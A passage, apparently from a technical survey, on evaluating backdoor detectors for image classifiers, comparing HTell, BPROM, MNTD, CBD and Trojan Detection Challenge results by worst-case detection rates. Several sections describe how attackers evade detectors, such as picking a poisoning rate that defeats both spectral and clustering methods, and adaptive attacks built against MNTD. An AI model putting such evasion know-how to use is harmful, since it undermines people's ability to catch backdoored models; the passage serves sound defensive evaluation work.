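The worst tested attack may require skill or access that real attackers lack. Lack of skill is a weak reason to leave an attack out, since many of the attacks in published tests come from free toolkits. Lack of access is a better reason, because someone who can only contribute training images can't use an attack that requires control of training. But a model-level detector usually examines a finished network from an outside supplier, who may have controlled both the data and the training. Testers can therefore report the detector's lowest score separately for each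 level of access.

Another objection is that one weak or unrealistic attack can determine the minimum. Suppose a detector catches 10% of networks whose attack success rate (ASR) is 15%, and 85% of networks whose ASR is 99%. The first attack sets the minimum, but the second does slightly more damage. The share of triggered images that succeed in undetected networks is

ASR × (1 − TPR)

which is 13.5% for the first attack and 14.9% for the second. Testers can report this product, or set a minimum ASR for including an attack. They should set it before seeing the detector's results, because afterwards it is easy to find a reason to exclude whichever attack did worst.

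The minimum depends on which attacks are tested, and adding attacks can only lower it or leave it unchanged. A researcher who tests 20 attacks may therefore report a lower minimum than one who tests five, even with a better detector. For this reason, minimums are best compared only when the lists of attacks are the same. The mean also depends on the list, so this isn't a reason to prefer it.

The minimum can still be misleading on its own. A detector that catches 12% of the backdoored networks from every attack has a higher minimum than detector A, although most users would prefer A. Reporting the average as well avoids this problem.

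### Head probing and its missing per-attack table

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the largest tests of a model-level detector. The detector, HTell, examines only a network's head, the last layer or layers, which turn internal features into class scores. HTell feeds the head random numbers instead of features and, for most architectures, averages each class's probability across these inputs. Backdoor training tends to enlarge the region of feature space that belongs to the target class, so random inputs should land there unusually often. If the highest average exceeds a threshold, HTell flags the network and reports the class with that average as the target. It takes about 13 milliseconds per network.

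Yu and colleagues used separate networks to choose a threshold for each architecture that maximised the TPR while keeping the FPR below 5%. On the main test of 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean networks, HTell had a TPR of 99.03% and an FPR of 2.11%. They report these results by dataset but not by attack, so the lowest TPR for any one attack is unknown. Its possible range can be worked out because the number of networks fits an equal split between ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and seven on Tiny ImageNet.

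| Dataset | FPR | Mean TPR | Missed networks | Networks per attack | Possible range of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.7% | 97.4% | 18 of 700 | 70 | 74.3% to 97.1% |
| GTSRB | 1.7% | 99.3% | 22 of 3,010 | 301 | 92.7% to 99.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2.4% | 99.4% | 7 of 1,120 | 160 | 95.6% to 99.4% |

The lower end of each range applies if all the misses came from one attack, and the upper end applies if they were spread as evenly as possible across the attacks. HTell can't have failed badly on any attack in this test, except perhaps on CIFAR-10, where it may have missed a quarter of the networks for one attack.

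Yu and colleagues do report some attacks separately in smaller tests. The next table combines their counts across datasets and architectures, with the FPR in brackets. DQ is the test described earlier, which looks for a class with unusually large weights in the last layer. LOTUS gives different groups of images different triggers, and Adaptive-patch trains the network to process triggered and clean images similarly. Bit-flip attacks change a few bits of the stored weights, and DFBA edits the weights directly without any training data. BadEncoder and DRUPE attack self-supervised training.

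| Attack | Backdoored networks | DQ | BARBIE | HTell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOTUS | 44 | 13.6% (0%) | 100% (61.4%) | 97.7% (4.5%) |
| Adaptive-patch | 44 | 97.7% (4.5%) | 97.7% (31.8%) | 100% (2.3%) |
| Bit-flip (two attacks) | 40 | 60.0% (0%) | 100% (15.0%) | 97.5% (0%) |
| DFBA | 64 | 51.6% (3.1%) | 100% (45.3%) | 100% (0%) |
| BadEncoder | 60 | 0% (0%) | 95.0% (10.0%) | 98.3% (0%) |
| DRUPE | 60 | 5.0% (0%) | 85.0% (10.0%) | 100% (0%) |
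| Mean TPR of the six rows | | 38.0% | 96.3% | 98.9% |
| Minimum TPR | | 0% | 85.0% | 97.5% |

The ranking is the same by mean and by minimum, but BARBIE's figures come with a much higher FPR than the other two detectors' figures. In its designers' experiments, BARBIE's FPR never exceeded 3.7%. Yu and colleagues suggest that it was higher here because their clean networks were more varied, having been trained from scratch with different seeds. A threshold that brought the FPR below 5% would lower BARBIE's TPR, but the published counts aren't enough to calculate by how much.

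DQ's FPR is below 5% in every row, so its results on different attacks are easier to compare. Its TPR would be 97.7% in a test with only Adaptive-patch and 13.6% in one with only LOTUS. The different architectures of the LOTUS and Adaptive-patch networks probably don't explain this gap, because on ResNet-18 alone, DQ caught 71 of 72 networks with ordinary patches and 4 of 22 with LOTUS.

HTell caught all 22 of those LOTUS networks, which is surprising because its signal should be similar to DQ's. When the head is a single layer and the random inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average raw score of class i is

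½ · (sum of the weights for class i) + biasᵢ

DQ and HTell use nearly the same sum, but HTell then converts the scores to probabilities and applies a different threshold. It isn't clear why that would make so much difference.

### Clean-label and all-to-all results

HTell usually looks for one dominant class, but Yu and colleagues explain that clean-label and all-to-all attacks may not produce one. For these attacks they used a variant, HTell-SIM, which compares a network's averages for all classes with the typical averages of clean networks. They adapted DQ in the same way and called the result DQ-SIM. For each clean-label attack, the table gives the number of networks detected out of 22, of which 10 were trained on CIFAR-10 and 12 on GTSRB.

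| Attack | DQ-SIM | BARBIE | HTell-SIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 12 | 22 | 21 |
| Label-consistent | 13 | 20 | 21 |
| Narcissus | 21 | 21 | 22 |
| DataFree | 13 | 22 | 22 |
| Mean TPR | 67.0% | 96.6% | 97.7% |
| Minimum TPR | 54.5% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| FPR (30 clean networks) | 26.7% | 30.0% | 10.0% |

Both measures again give the same order, but the minimums of BARBIE and HTell-SIM differ by a single network. None of the three detectors kept its FPR below 5%.

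Pooling the two datasets raises DQ-SIM's lowest detection rate. DQ-SIM caught all 12 DataFree networks on GTSRB but only one of ten on CIFAR-10, so its lowest rate is 10% if each combination of attack and dataset counts separately. The worst attack also differs between detectors. Narcissus was the easiest of the four attacks for DQ-SIM to detect, but in experiments by Yang and colleagues it was the hardest of three clean-label attacks for MM-BD.

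The all-to-all test had 700 backdoored networks, five for each combination of attack, architecture and dataset. Yu and colleagues report the results by architecture, so the minimum in the next table is over combinations of architecture and dataset, not over attacks.

| | DQ-SIM | BARBIE | HTell-SIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean TPR | 78.6% | 84.6% | 99.0% |
| Minimum TPR | 4% (VGG-16, CIFAR-10) | 50% (PreactResNet-18, both datasets) | 90% (PreactResNet-18, CIFAR-10) |
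| FPR | 31.4% | 57.1% | 3.8% |

HTell-SIM's 90% means it caught 45 of 50 networks. With five networks per attack, it could have missed all five for one attack and none for the other nine. Over all architectures and both datasets, its TPR on the worst attack could be anywhere from 90% to 98.6%.

A user doesn't know in advance whether to expect an ordinary, clean-label or all-to-all backdoor, so they would need to run both HTell and HTell-SIM. Flagging a network when either detector flags it would give an FPR at least as high as the higher of the two detectors' FPRs, which was 10% in the clean-label test. No published minimum covers this combined procedure.

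Yu and colleagues also ranked networks in mixed sets that imitated a public collection containing some backdoored networks. In the set with ten backdoored and 100 clean networks, average precision on CIFAR-10 ranged from 91.5% to 100%, depending on the architecture. These are strong results, since a random ranking would score about 9%. But a ranking with nine backdoored networks at the top and the tenth in 69th place would also score 91.5%. If that tenth network carried a different attack from the others, the detector would have failed on that attack despite its high average precision. The published results for the mixed sets don't separate the attacks.

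These minimums cover only the attacks tested. The true minimum is much lower, since HTell's TPR fell to 5% on GTSRB when Yu and colleagues kept the head fixed during poisoning.

### BPROM's results for each attack

*Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces BPROM, a model-level detector that needs only a network's outputs. BPROM surrounds photographs from an unrelated dataset with a border of adjustable pixels and tunes the border until the suspect network classifies the photographs as well as it can. Huang and colleagues argue that backdoored networks adapt less well to this new task because the target class borders every other class in feature space. A classifier trained on the outputs of 20 example networks, half of them with a BadNets backdoor, then labels the suspect network as clean or backdoored.

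The main comparison includes BPROM and ten other detectors, of which only MM-BD is also model-level. The other nine score individual images, so their results aren't comparable with BPROM's. The table gives AUROCs for ResNet-18 networks, with eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and seven on Tiny ImageNet.

| Dataset | Detector | Mean AUROC | Minimum AUROC | Attack with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
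| CIFAR-10 | BPROM | 1.000 | 1.000 | None lower than the rest |
| CIFAR-10 | MM-BD | 0.838 | 0.633 | Blend |
| GTSRB | BPROM | 0.983 | 0.933 | Bpp and WaNet |
| GTSRB | MM-BD | 0.667 | 0.500 | Trojan (patch) |
| Tiny ImageNet | BPROM | 0.979 | 0.900 | Trojan (patch) |
| Tiny ImageNet | MM-BD | 0.715 | 0.467 | Trojan (patch) and WaNet |

BPROM leads on both measures, but its lead may be smaller than reported. With 30 clean and 30 backdoored networks there are 900 pairs, so an AUROC can take hundreds of values, yet every MM-BD figure is a multiple of 1/30. This suggests that Huang and colleagues calculated MM-BD's AUROC from its yes-or-no verdicts, which would make it equal to balanced accuracy and probably lower than an AUROC based on MM-BD's full scores. Readers can't recalculate either detector's TPR at a chosen FPR from these results.

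BPROM's minimum AUROC on GTSRB, 0.933 for WaNet, is also uncertain. The F1 score for the same attack, dataset and architecture is 1.000, which requires every verdict to be correct. Some threshold would then separate clean from backdoored models perfectly, so the AUROC would have to be 1. The two figures may come from different runs, or one may be a mistake. A mistake in one of eight results changes the mean by an eighth of its size, but it can change the minimum by its full size.

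Poisoning rates make a bigger difference to BPROM's minimum. The perfect CIFAR-10 score for Blend comes from networks trained with a 0.3% poisoning rate. In a separate experiment, the AUROC for Blend was 0.607 at 5%, 0.933 at 10% and 1.000 at 20%. Huang and colleagues don't explain why BPROM did so much worse at 5% than at 0.3%. If each poisoning rate counts as a separate attack, BPROM's minimum on CIFAR-10 falls from 1.000 to 0.607.

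The main comparison leaves out clean-label and all-to-all attacks, which are harder for BPROM to detect. Its lowest score against clean-label attacks was 0.78, on the label-consistent attack. Huang and colleagues say that BPROM detects all-to-all backdoors poorly, but they give no figures.

### A change of ranking among detectors of poisoned images

In *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a study of dataset-level detection, detectors rank differently by average performance than by performance against the worst tested attack. The paper builds on SCALE-UP, the test described earlier that multiplies pixel values. Scaling can wash out a trigger, and it can leave the model's prediction unchanged for a clean image of a dark object. Pal and colleagues therefore search for a mask that covers the part of the image containing the trigger.

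The method starts with a mask that keeps the whole image. It multiplies each masked image by several numbers. For each number, it adds 1 to the image's score if the prediction stays the same and subtracts 1 if it changes. It treats images with a positive score as poisoned, adjusts the mask to make their predictions more stable, and repeats the process. It needs no clean data, and its threshold is always zero.

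The table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10 over eight attacks. SD-FCT measures how far an image's internal features move when the image is transformed.

| Method | Mean AUROC | Rank by mean | Minimum AUROC | Rank by minimum | Attack with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues' method | 0.894 | 1 | 0.575 | 1 | DFST |
| STRIP | 0.846 | 2 | 0.138 | 5 | Adap-Blend |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 0.794 | 3 | 0.452 | 2 | Adap-Blend |
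| SD-FCT | 0.721 | 4 | 0.412 | 3 | WaNet |
| SCALE-UP | 0.656 | 5 | 0.331 | 4 | Adap-Blend |

STRIP falls from second place to last. It had an AUROC above 0.98 on five of the eight attacks, but on Adap-Blend it usually gave poisoned images a lower suspicion score than clean ones. Adap-Blend's lower poisoning rate, 0.3% compared with 10% for the other attacks, may be part of the reason.

Pal and colleagues' method had its lowest AUROC against DFST, an attack on the network's deep features. This estimate is imprecise because the AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.17 over three runs. Without DFST, the method's lowest AUROC would be 0.905.

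They also report the TPR and FPR at the method's built-in threshold, but not for DFST, the attack on which the method did worst. Over the other seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the mean TPR is 96.7%, the minimum is 87.9% (for WaNet), and the FPRs are between 10% and 16%.

When a detector screens a dataset, the attack with the lowest TPR isn't always the most harmful. Pal and colleagues removed the images that their method flagged and retrained the network. On CIFAR-10, the method caught 87.9% of WaNet images, and the retrained networks had an average ASR of 33%. On ImageNet200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it caught 93.5% of Blend images, but the ASR after retraining was still 89%. The premise that harm doesn't depend on the attack is therefore weaker for datasets than for whole networks, where a miss always leaves the entire backdoor in place. Testers of dataset-level detectors could report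 the highest ASR after retraining alongside the lowest TPR.

### Two detectors that failed together

Combining detectors improves performance against the worst tested attack only if they fail on different attacks. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, Tamang (2026) combined two dataset-level methods that turned out to have the same weakness. One, a version of activation clustering, flags the smaller cluster in a class only if it makes up at most 35% of the class. The other, a spectral method, finds the direction in which a class's activations vary most and scores each image by its squared distance from the class average along that direction. The combined score weights the image's spectral rank within its class and the clustering flag equally.

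Tamang put a 3 × 3 white patch on CIFAR-10 images and trained five networks at each poisoning rate. Every network had the same type of attack, so the worst-case result is a minimum over poisoning rates, not types of attack.

| Poisoning rate | Share of the target class poisoned | ASR | Clustering TPR | Spectral AUROC | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.934 | 0.968 |
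| 5% | 33.3% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.811 | 0.963 |
| 10% | 50.0% | 97.2% | 0.0% | 0.545 | 0.545 |

At 10%, clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs. The combined score then depended only on the spectral rank, so it did no better than the spectral method alone. If the test had stopped at 5%, clustering would have had a mean TPR of 93.8% and a minimum of 91.6%. Including the 10% rate lowers the mean to 62.5% and the minimum to zero.

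The 35% limit probably explains why clustering failed. If the poisoning rate is p and the target class originally made up a share q of the data, the poisoned share of the class is p/(q + p). With q = 10%, this exceeds 35% once p is above about 5.4%. Tamang points out that this explanation assumes the two clusters match the poisoned and clean images, which the experiment didn't check.

Tamang doesn't explain why the spectral method fails, but the cause may be the same. Suppose the poisoned and clean images in the target class form two groups a distance D apart, and a share ε of the class is poisoned. The class average then lies between the groups, εD from the clean images and (1 − ε)D from the poisoned ones. When ε is small, the poisoned images are much further from the average and get high scores. When ε is one half, both groups are equally far from it and the scores can't separate them.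 If this is right, an attacker can defeat both methods through the choice of poisoning rate. Tamang's software is free to install, so an attacker could discover this weakness by trying a few rates.

### Why the observed minimum is usually too low

Small test sets make the minimum look worse than it is. Suppose a detector's true TPR is 90% on each of ten attacks, and a tester trains 20 networks per attack. The chance of missing four or more of the 20 networks for a given attack is 13.3%. The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten attacks is

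1 − (1 − 0.133)¹⁰ ≈ 0.76

About 76% of such tests would therefore give a minimum of 80% or lower, even though the detector's true performance is at least 90% on every attack.

The measured TPR for any single attack is right on average, but the minimum picks out whichever attack had the worst luck. In symbols, if Xₐ is the measured TPR for attack a, then

E[min Xₐ] ≤ min E[Xₐ]

The bias is largest when the true rates are close together. If the true rate is 10% on one attack and 99% on the others, that attack will almost always have the lowest result, so luck has little effect on which one the tester picks.

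Testing more attacks increases the bias. In the example above, the chance that the minimum is 80% or lower is 51% with five attacks and 94% with 20. A tester who adds attacks may therefore report a lower minimum even if the added attacks are no harder to detect.

### Measuring the minimum more accurately

Training more networks per attack reduces the bias, but slowly. The next table keeps the ten attacks and the true TPR of 90%.

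| Networks per attack | Total networks | Average observed minimum | Chance of a minimum of 80% or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 78.8% | 76% |
| 50 | 500 | 83.1% | 22% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 85.2% | 2% |

Confidence intervals show how much of a low result could be due to luck, but they must account for the worst result having been chosen because it was the lowest. One simple way is to divide the permitted 5% error by the number of attacks. With ten attacks, each gets a 99.5% interval. For 16 detections out of 20, that interval runs from 47% to 97%, so the result is consistent with both a true TPR of 90% and a serious weakness.

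The tester can train fewer networks by retesting only the worst attack. The tester trains 20 networks for each of ten attacks, finds the attack with the lowest TPR, then trains 100 new networks for that attack and reports the TPR on those. This takes 300 networks, instead of the 1,000 needed to train 100 for every attack. The new result has no selection bias, because the tester did not use the new networks to choose the attack. If several attacks have similar true rates, the tester may pick the wrong one, and the new TPR will then tend to be slightly higher than the lowest true rate. Retesting the two or three attacks with the lowest TPRs makes this less likely, but reporting the lowest of the new results brings back a little of the selection bias.

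Whichever design they use, testers should publish the number of networks tested and detected for each attack, and the FPR at the same threshold. Readers can then calculate the mean and the minimum, leave out attacks that their own adversaries couldn't carry out, and see whether a low minimum comes from two missed networks or from 50. For HTell's main test, one row for each attack on each dataset would have given exact values instead of the ranges calculated above.

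## Attacks the detector was not tuned for

If developers test a detector on the same attacks they used to build and tune it, it may perform worse against future attackers than its score suggests. Tests can be ranked by severity into three kinds, which differ in what is new to the detector.

| Test | What is new to the detector | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Known attack | The networks, which have new seeds and often new triggers and target classes | It works against attackers who use the same attack |
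| Held-out attack | The type of attack | It also works against some attacks missing from the tuning set |
| Adaptive attack | An attack that someone designed with knowledge of the detector | It withstood that person's best attempt |

Most published scores come from known-attack tests, such as Kolouri and colleagues' test on new patch triggers.

About 58% of the defence papers in Abad and colleagues' survey include an adaptive attacker, but a detector that survives one adaptive attack may still fail against a better one.

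### How tuning absorbs information about attacks

Suppose a detector gives suspicion scores of 10 to 40 to clean networks, 80 to 95 to networks with patch triggers, and 45 to 55 to networks with warping triggers. The tester sets the threshold halfway between the highest clean score and the lowest backdoored score in the tuning set.

| Backdoored networks in the tuning set | Threshold | True positive rate (TPR) on patches | TPR on warps |
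|---|---|---|---|
| Patches only | 60 | 100% | 0% |
| Patches and warps | 42.5 | 100% | 100% |

The detector computes the same scores in both rows, and its AUROC is 1 for both attacks. It detects the warping triggers only if the tester already has examples of them.

A trained detector is fitted more closely to the attacks it was tuned on, because it also learns which properties of a network to use. If patch backdoors enlarge certain weights in the last layer, a classifier trained on patches may rely on those weights alone. Networks backdoored by a held-out attack that does not change the last layer would then get the same scores as clean networks, and no threshold could separate them. A held-out test should therefore report AUROC as well as the TPR at the original threshold. If the TPR is low, a high AUROC means that the threshold is wrong for the new attack, and a low AUROC means that the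 detector's scores do not separate the backdoored networks from clean ones.

Developers also tune a detector when they use attack results to choose between versions of it. A researcher who tries 20 versions and keeps the one that does best on ten attacks has used all ten for tuning, even if they set the final threshold using only clean networks.

### A leave-one-attack-out test

Testers can measure the effect of this information with networks they already have. For a test set with k attacks, the procedure is:

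1. Choose one attack and remove all its backdoored networks from the tuning set.
2. Divide the clean networks into a tuning group and a test group.
3. Train the detector, choose its settings and set its threshold, using only the other k − 1 attacks and the clean tuning group.
4. Fix all of these choices.
5. Run the detector on the removed networks and the clean test group, and record the TPR, false positive rate (FPR) and AUROC.
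6. Repeat the procedure for each attack, and report all k results.

This requires tuning the detector k times but not training more networks to test. To measure how much tuning on an attack helps the detector, testers can repeat step 3 with some of that attack's networks included and test on the rest. The two tuning sets should have the same number of backdoored networks, since a detector may do worse simply because it was tuned on fewer examples.

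Testing a detector on a held-out attack can be too easy if the detector was tuned on similar attacks. For example, if the available attacks are four kinds of patch and one warp, holding out one kind of patch leaves three others to learn from. Holding out all four kinds of patch is a stricter test. Testers can also hold out a label mapping or a training procedure.

### MNTD on unseen attacks

Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), a 2019 detector that learns from example networks, was among the early detectors tested on attacks missing from their training examples. Its 2,048 backdoored examples each had a single target class and either a patch or a blended trigger. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* reports how well it detected other kinds of backdoor. The parameter attack in the table modifies a trained network without using the original training data.

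| Backdoored networks in the test | AUROC on MNIST | AUROC on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (known) | 99.77% | 91.95% |
| Blended (known) | 99.99% | 95.45% |
| Five unseen trigger shapes | 96.73% to 99.93% | 89.38% to 97.57% |
| All-to-all mapping | 99.95% | 98.62% |
| Parameter attack | 99.99% | 98.87% |
| Latent Backdoor | 99.07% | 92.78% |

The held-out attacks were not consistently harder than the known ones. On CIFAR-10, MNTD's AUROC was almost seven points higher for all-to-all backdoors than for the patch attacks it had trained on, perhaps because an all-to-all backdoor affects every class. Training on patch and blended attacks also helped MNTD recognise other attacks. A version trained only on clean networks did no better than chance on the parameter attack.

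These attacks still had a lot in common with the training examples. All used fixed patterns rather than warping or input-specific triggers, and the parameter and Latent Backdoor attacks used patches between four and eight pixels wide. Qiu and colleagues found that MNTD partly recognised well-trained networks instead of backdoored ones, and this confounding could also have affected these results.

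MNTD did less well on unfamiliar architectures. In a test on cat-versus-dog classifiers, it was trained on five architectures and tested on a sixth. Its AUROC ranged from 81% to 90%, depending on which architecture was left out. Each architecture had only 16 clean and 16 backdoored networks, so the differences between architectures are unreliable.

Later results from other researchers were much worse. *CBD*, a 2023 paper by Xiang, Xiong and Li, set MNTD's threshold for a false positive rate of 5% and tested it on three fixed triggers. MNTD caught between 75% and 100% of the backdoored networks on CIFAR-10, but no more than 20% on GTSRB or SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

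In MNTD's adaptive test, an attacker with full knowledge of the trained detector could always evade it, with almost no loss of accuracy or attack success rate (ASR). To counter this, a modified version sets part of the detector to secret random values, which the defender can redraw for each check.

| Dataset and trigger | AUROC of the randomised version | AUROC under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
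| MNIST, patch | 99.37% | 88.54% |
| MNIST, blended | 99.54% | 81.86% |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 96.97% | 94.83% |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 84.39% | 75.60% |

The randomised version is much harder to evade, but the same people designed both it and the attack in the last column. An attacker who learned the random values would have the same advantage as the attacker who always succeeded.

### Semantic backdoors

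*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) sets a detector's threshold on one version of an attack and tests the detector on other versions. The trigger for a semantic backdoor is a kind of natural image from outside the network's classes, with no added pattern. For example, a backdoored CIFAR-10 network might classify pictures of fruit as horses.

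In the scenario, a consumer-protection authority secretly orders a network from a company that trains them for customers. The authority knows the training data and the training method, so it can train its own reference networks, normally 14 clean and 14 backdoored. It runs a set of images through the company's network and the clean reference networks, and measures how much their outputs differ. The suspicion score is the median difference. The authority sets the threshold that maximises Youden's J on the reference networks, where

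J = TPR − FPR

J is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for guessing.

Berta and colleagues began with a known-attack test, classifying each of the 28 networks with a threshold set on the other 27. On CIFAR-10, the best J was 0.86 for ordinarily trained networks and 1.00 for adversarially trained ones. Even a perfect result on 28 networks is consistent with a true J as low as 0.80.

Semantic backdoors were effectively a held-out attack for some of the older detectors in the comparison. K-Arm, which searches for small triggers, had a J of 0.36 on normally trained CIFAR-10 networks and about zero on adversarially trained ones. On Imagenette, its J was zero for both kinds of training. Another detector, DFTND, labelled every CIFAR-10 network clean.

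The researchers then designed an adaptive attack with five settings. They chose the threshold using networks made with one setting, or with the ordinary attack, and applied it to networks made with another setting. They report that J was small in only a few combinations, and that thresholds from the ordinary attack worked well on the adaptive versions. This shows that the threshold transfers between versions of one attack, but not that it would transfer to a different kind of attack.

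The adaptive attack had also influenced the detector's design before this test. Berta and colleagues had compared several sets of images for measuring the differences between networks. The classifier's own test images were among the best choices on ordinary backdoors, but the researchers chose images generated from the suspect network because these worked best against the adaptive attack. They then used them in the transfer test.

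That choice made a large difference on a set of 25 clean and 25 backdoored Imagenette networks, in which 15 of the backdoored networks carried the adaptive attack.

| Images used for the comparison | J on ordinary backdoors | J on the mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Images generated from the suspect network | 0.86 | 0.72 |

A J of 0.72 on this set means 43 correct verdicts out of 50. The authority's 180 reference networks for the mixed test included some with the adaptive attack, so the result measures detection of a known attack. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that someone may find a better adaptive attack.

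### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge tested both detectors and attacks designed to evade them. According to Mazeika and colleagues, 193 teams joined and 70 made submissions. The main detection track had 3,000 networks, split equally between MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. Half had backdoors with patch or blended triggers and all-to-one mappings. The organisers had made these backdoors harder to detect than standard ones.

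| Track | Networks | Measure | Organisers' best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3,000, half backdoored | AUROC | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Finding the target class | 2,000, all backdoored | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Finding the trigger's location and shape | 2,000, all backdoored | Overlap with the true area | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Evasion | 200 backdoored MNIST networks per entry | Highest AUROC among three detectors (lower is better) | 73.9% | 49.3% |
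| Final round | 1,000 MNIST networks, half backdoored | AUROC | 60.3% | 100% |

The winning detector had an AUROC of 99.98%. The final test set had 500 clean and 500 backdoored networks, so there were 250,000 pairs of one clean and one backdoored network, and the detector ranked only about 50 of them in the wrong order. The winning team trained a classifier on simple statistics of the weights in each layer. Neural Cleanse, the best baseline, had an AUROC of 73.7%.

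Entrants in the evasion track had to submit backdoored networks with an attack success rate above 97%. The organisers ran MNTD and two simpler detectors on them and recorded the highest of the three AUROCs. This was 94.1% for standard backdoors, 73.9% for the organisers' own hard-to-detect backdoors, and 49.3%, 52.6% and 54.2% for the top three entries.

This scoring rule was flawed because a detector with an AUROC below 50% still separates the two groups to some extent, but in the wrong direction, as MIA did against one attack in the object-detection test. Reversing the detector's scores changes its AUROC to 100% minus the original.

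If the three detectors had AUROCs of 49%, 30% and 10% on an entry, the challenge would score it at 49%, the highest of the three. That looks like successful evasion, but reversing the third detector's scores would give an AUROC of 90%. The rule rewarded entrants for pushing an AUROC down to 10%, even though 50% would have been better evasion. A better rule would take the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC for each detector, then score the entry by the highest of the three results.

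A defender can use reversed scores only after noticing the reversal, which usually requires labelled examples. Someone who used the third detector as published would do worse than guessing. Mazeika and colleagues report that all the winning entries still beat the organisers' hard-to-detect networks after allowing for the flaw, and that they reduced MNTD's performance to chance.

For the final round, the organisers made 1,000 new networks with the method of the second-placed evasion team. MNTD and ABS (which stimulates individual neurons) performed at chance on these networks, and Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of 60.3%. But two teams' detectors reached 100%, and a third reached 99.7%, so backdoors that evade known detectors may still be caught by new ones. The final round did not include networks from the first-placed evasion team, so the 100% does not apply to that team's entry, which scored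 49.3%.

The winners also had labelled examples of the same attack, so this was a known-attack test by the definitions above, although the attack was unusually difficult. A buyer with a single suspect network has no such examples, and the challenge did not test the winning detectors without them. They may do worse in that setting, as TrojAI's detectors usually did on networks from other rounds.

In the evasion track, MNTD failed even though the organisers had trained it on some of the submitted networks before testing it on the others. The winners succeeded because they had both labelled examples and a detector that could use them.

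An attack is adaptive only relative to a particular detector. The evasion entrants tried to defeat MNTD and the two simpler detectors, and the competition ended before anyone could adapt an attack to the detectors that won the final round.

### A detector with a guarantee

All these tests use a finite list of attacks. Xiang and colleagues' certified backdoor detector (CBD) is instead guaranteed to detect any attack whose trigger meets a mathematical condition, even if nobody has tested that attack.

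CBD takes one clean image from each class and makes 1,024 copies of it, each with different random noise. It records the share of each image's copies that the network assigns to each class, averages these shares over the images, and uses the largest average as its suspicion score. If noise doesn't affect the predictions of a clean four-class network, each class gets a quarter of the copies and the score is 0.25. In a backdoored network, some noisy copies may fall into the trigger's region, which raises the target class's share.

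The threshold comes from clean networks that the defender trains on a small dataset. Let τ be the threshold and σ the standard deviation of the noise. CBD is certain to detect a backdoor if

Δ < σ [ Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(τ) ]

where Δ is the largest distance that the trigger moves any of the sampled images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In this formula, π is not prevalence. It measures how well the trigger survives noise. For each image, the researchers add the trigger, then noise, and find the share of noisy copies that the network assigns to the target class. The lowest of these shares is π. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution.

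The proof works because noisy copies of an image and of its triggered version overlap if the trigger is small compared with the noise. The network must then assign at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ) of the noisy copies without the trigger to the target class. If that share is above τ for every image, so is the average, and CBD raises an alarm.

For example, suppose σ is 1.14, the value Xiang and colleagues used in one CIFAR-10 experiment, and τ is 0.5. The guarantee then covers triggers with Δ up to 1.46 if 90% of the noisy triggered copies go to the target class, but only up to 0.29 if 60% do. A 3 × 3 colour patch that changes each of its 27 pixel values by half the full range has a Δ of 2.6, so the guarantee would cover it only if about 99% of the noisy copies went to the target class.

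A user can't check the condition on a suspect network, because that requires the trigger. The guarantee describes which attacks CBD will catch, but a network may still have a backdoor when CBD raises no alarm.

The main experiment used random patterns with Δ no greater than 0.75. Spread evenly over a 32 × 32 colour image, a Δ of 0.75 changes each pixel value by about 3.5 brightness levels out of 255. For each dataset, Xiang and colleagues trained 50 backdoored networks with an ASR of at least 90% and 50 clean networks. The table gives the best results across the settings they tried.

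| Dataset | Backdoored networks detected | Detection guaranteed | Clean networks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| SVHN | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 72% | 40% | 10% |

The certified rate can't exceed the detection rate, since CBD must detect every attack that meets the condition. On Tiny ImageNet, CBD detected 36 of the 50 backdoored networks, but its guarantee covered only 20.

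The gap was wider for some standard triggers. The next table shows results averaged over GTSRB, SVHN and CIFAR-10, with 20 networks for each trigger and dataset.

| Trigger | Detected | Detection guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 86.7% | 35.0% |
| Chessboard pattern | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Blended | 81.7% | 51.7% |

CBD also comes with a limit on false alarms. With many clean reference networks, CBD's FPR should be at most about

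α + (1 − α)β

where α is the chosen significance level and β is the share of reference networks with the highest scores that the defender discards as outliers. With α at 5%, the limit is 5% if the defender discards none and 24% if the defender discards a fifth. The second table used the latter setting, and CBD flagged five of the 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks. The limit also assumes that the reference networks, which have little training data, tend to have higher scores than properly trained clean networks. Xiang and colleagues found this on all four datasets, but it may not hold for every clean network a user examines.

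The guarantee excludes networks with several triggers or target classes. WaNet's warping trigger doesn't survive noise well, so the guarantee doesn't cover it either, and CBD failed to detect it. Xiang and colleagues argue that such attacks are less of a threat, since adding noise to each incoming image and taking a majority vote greatly reduces WaNet's ASR with little loss of accuracy. But someone who relied on CBD alone, without adding the noise, would deploy the backdoored network unprotected.

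### Theoretical limits on detection

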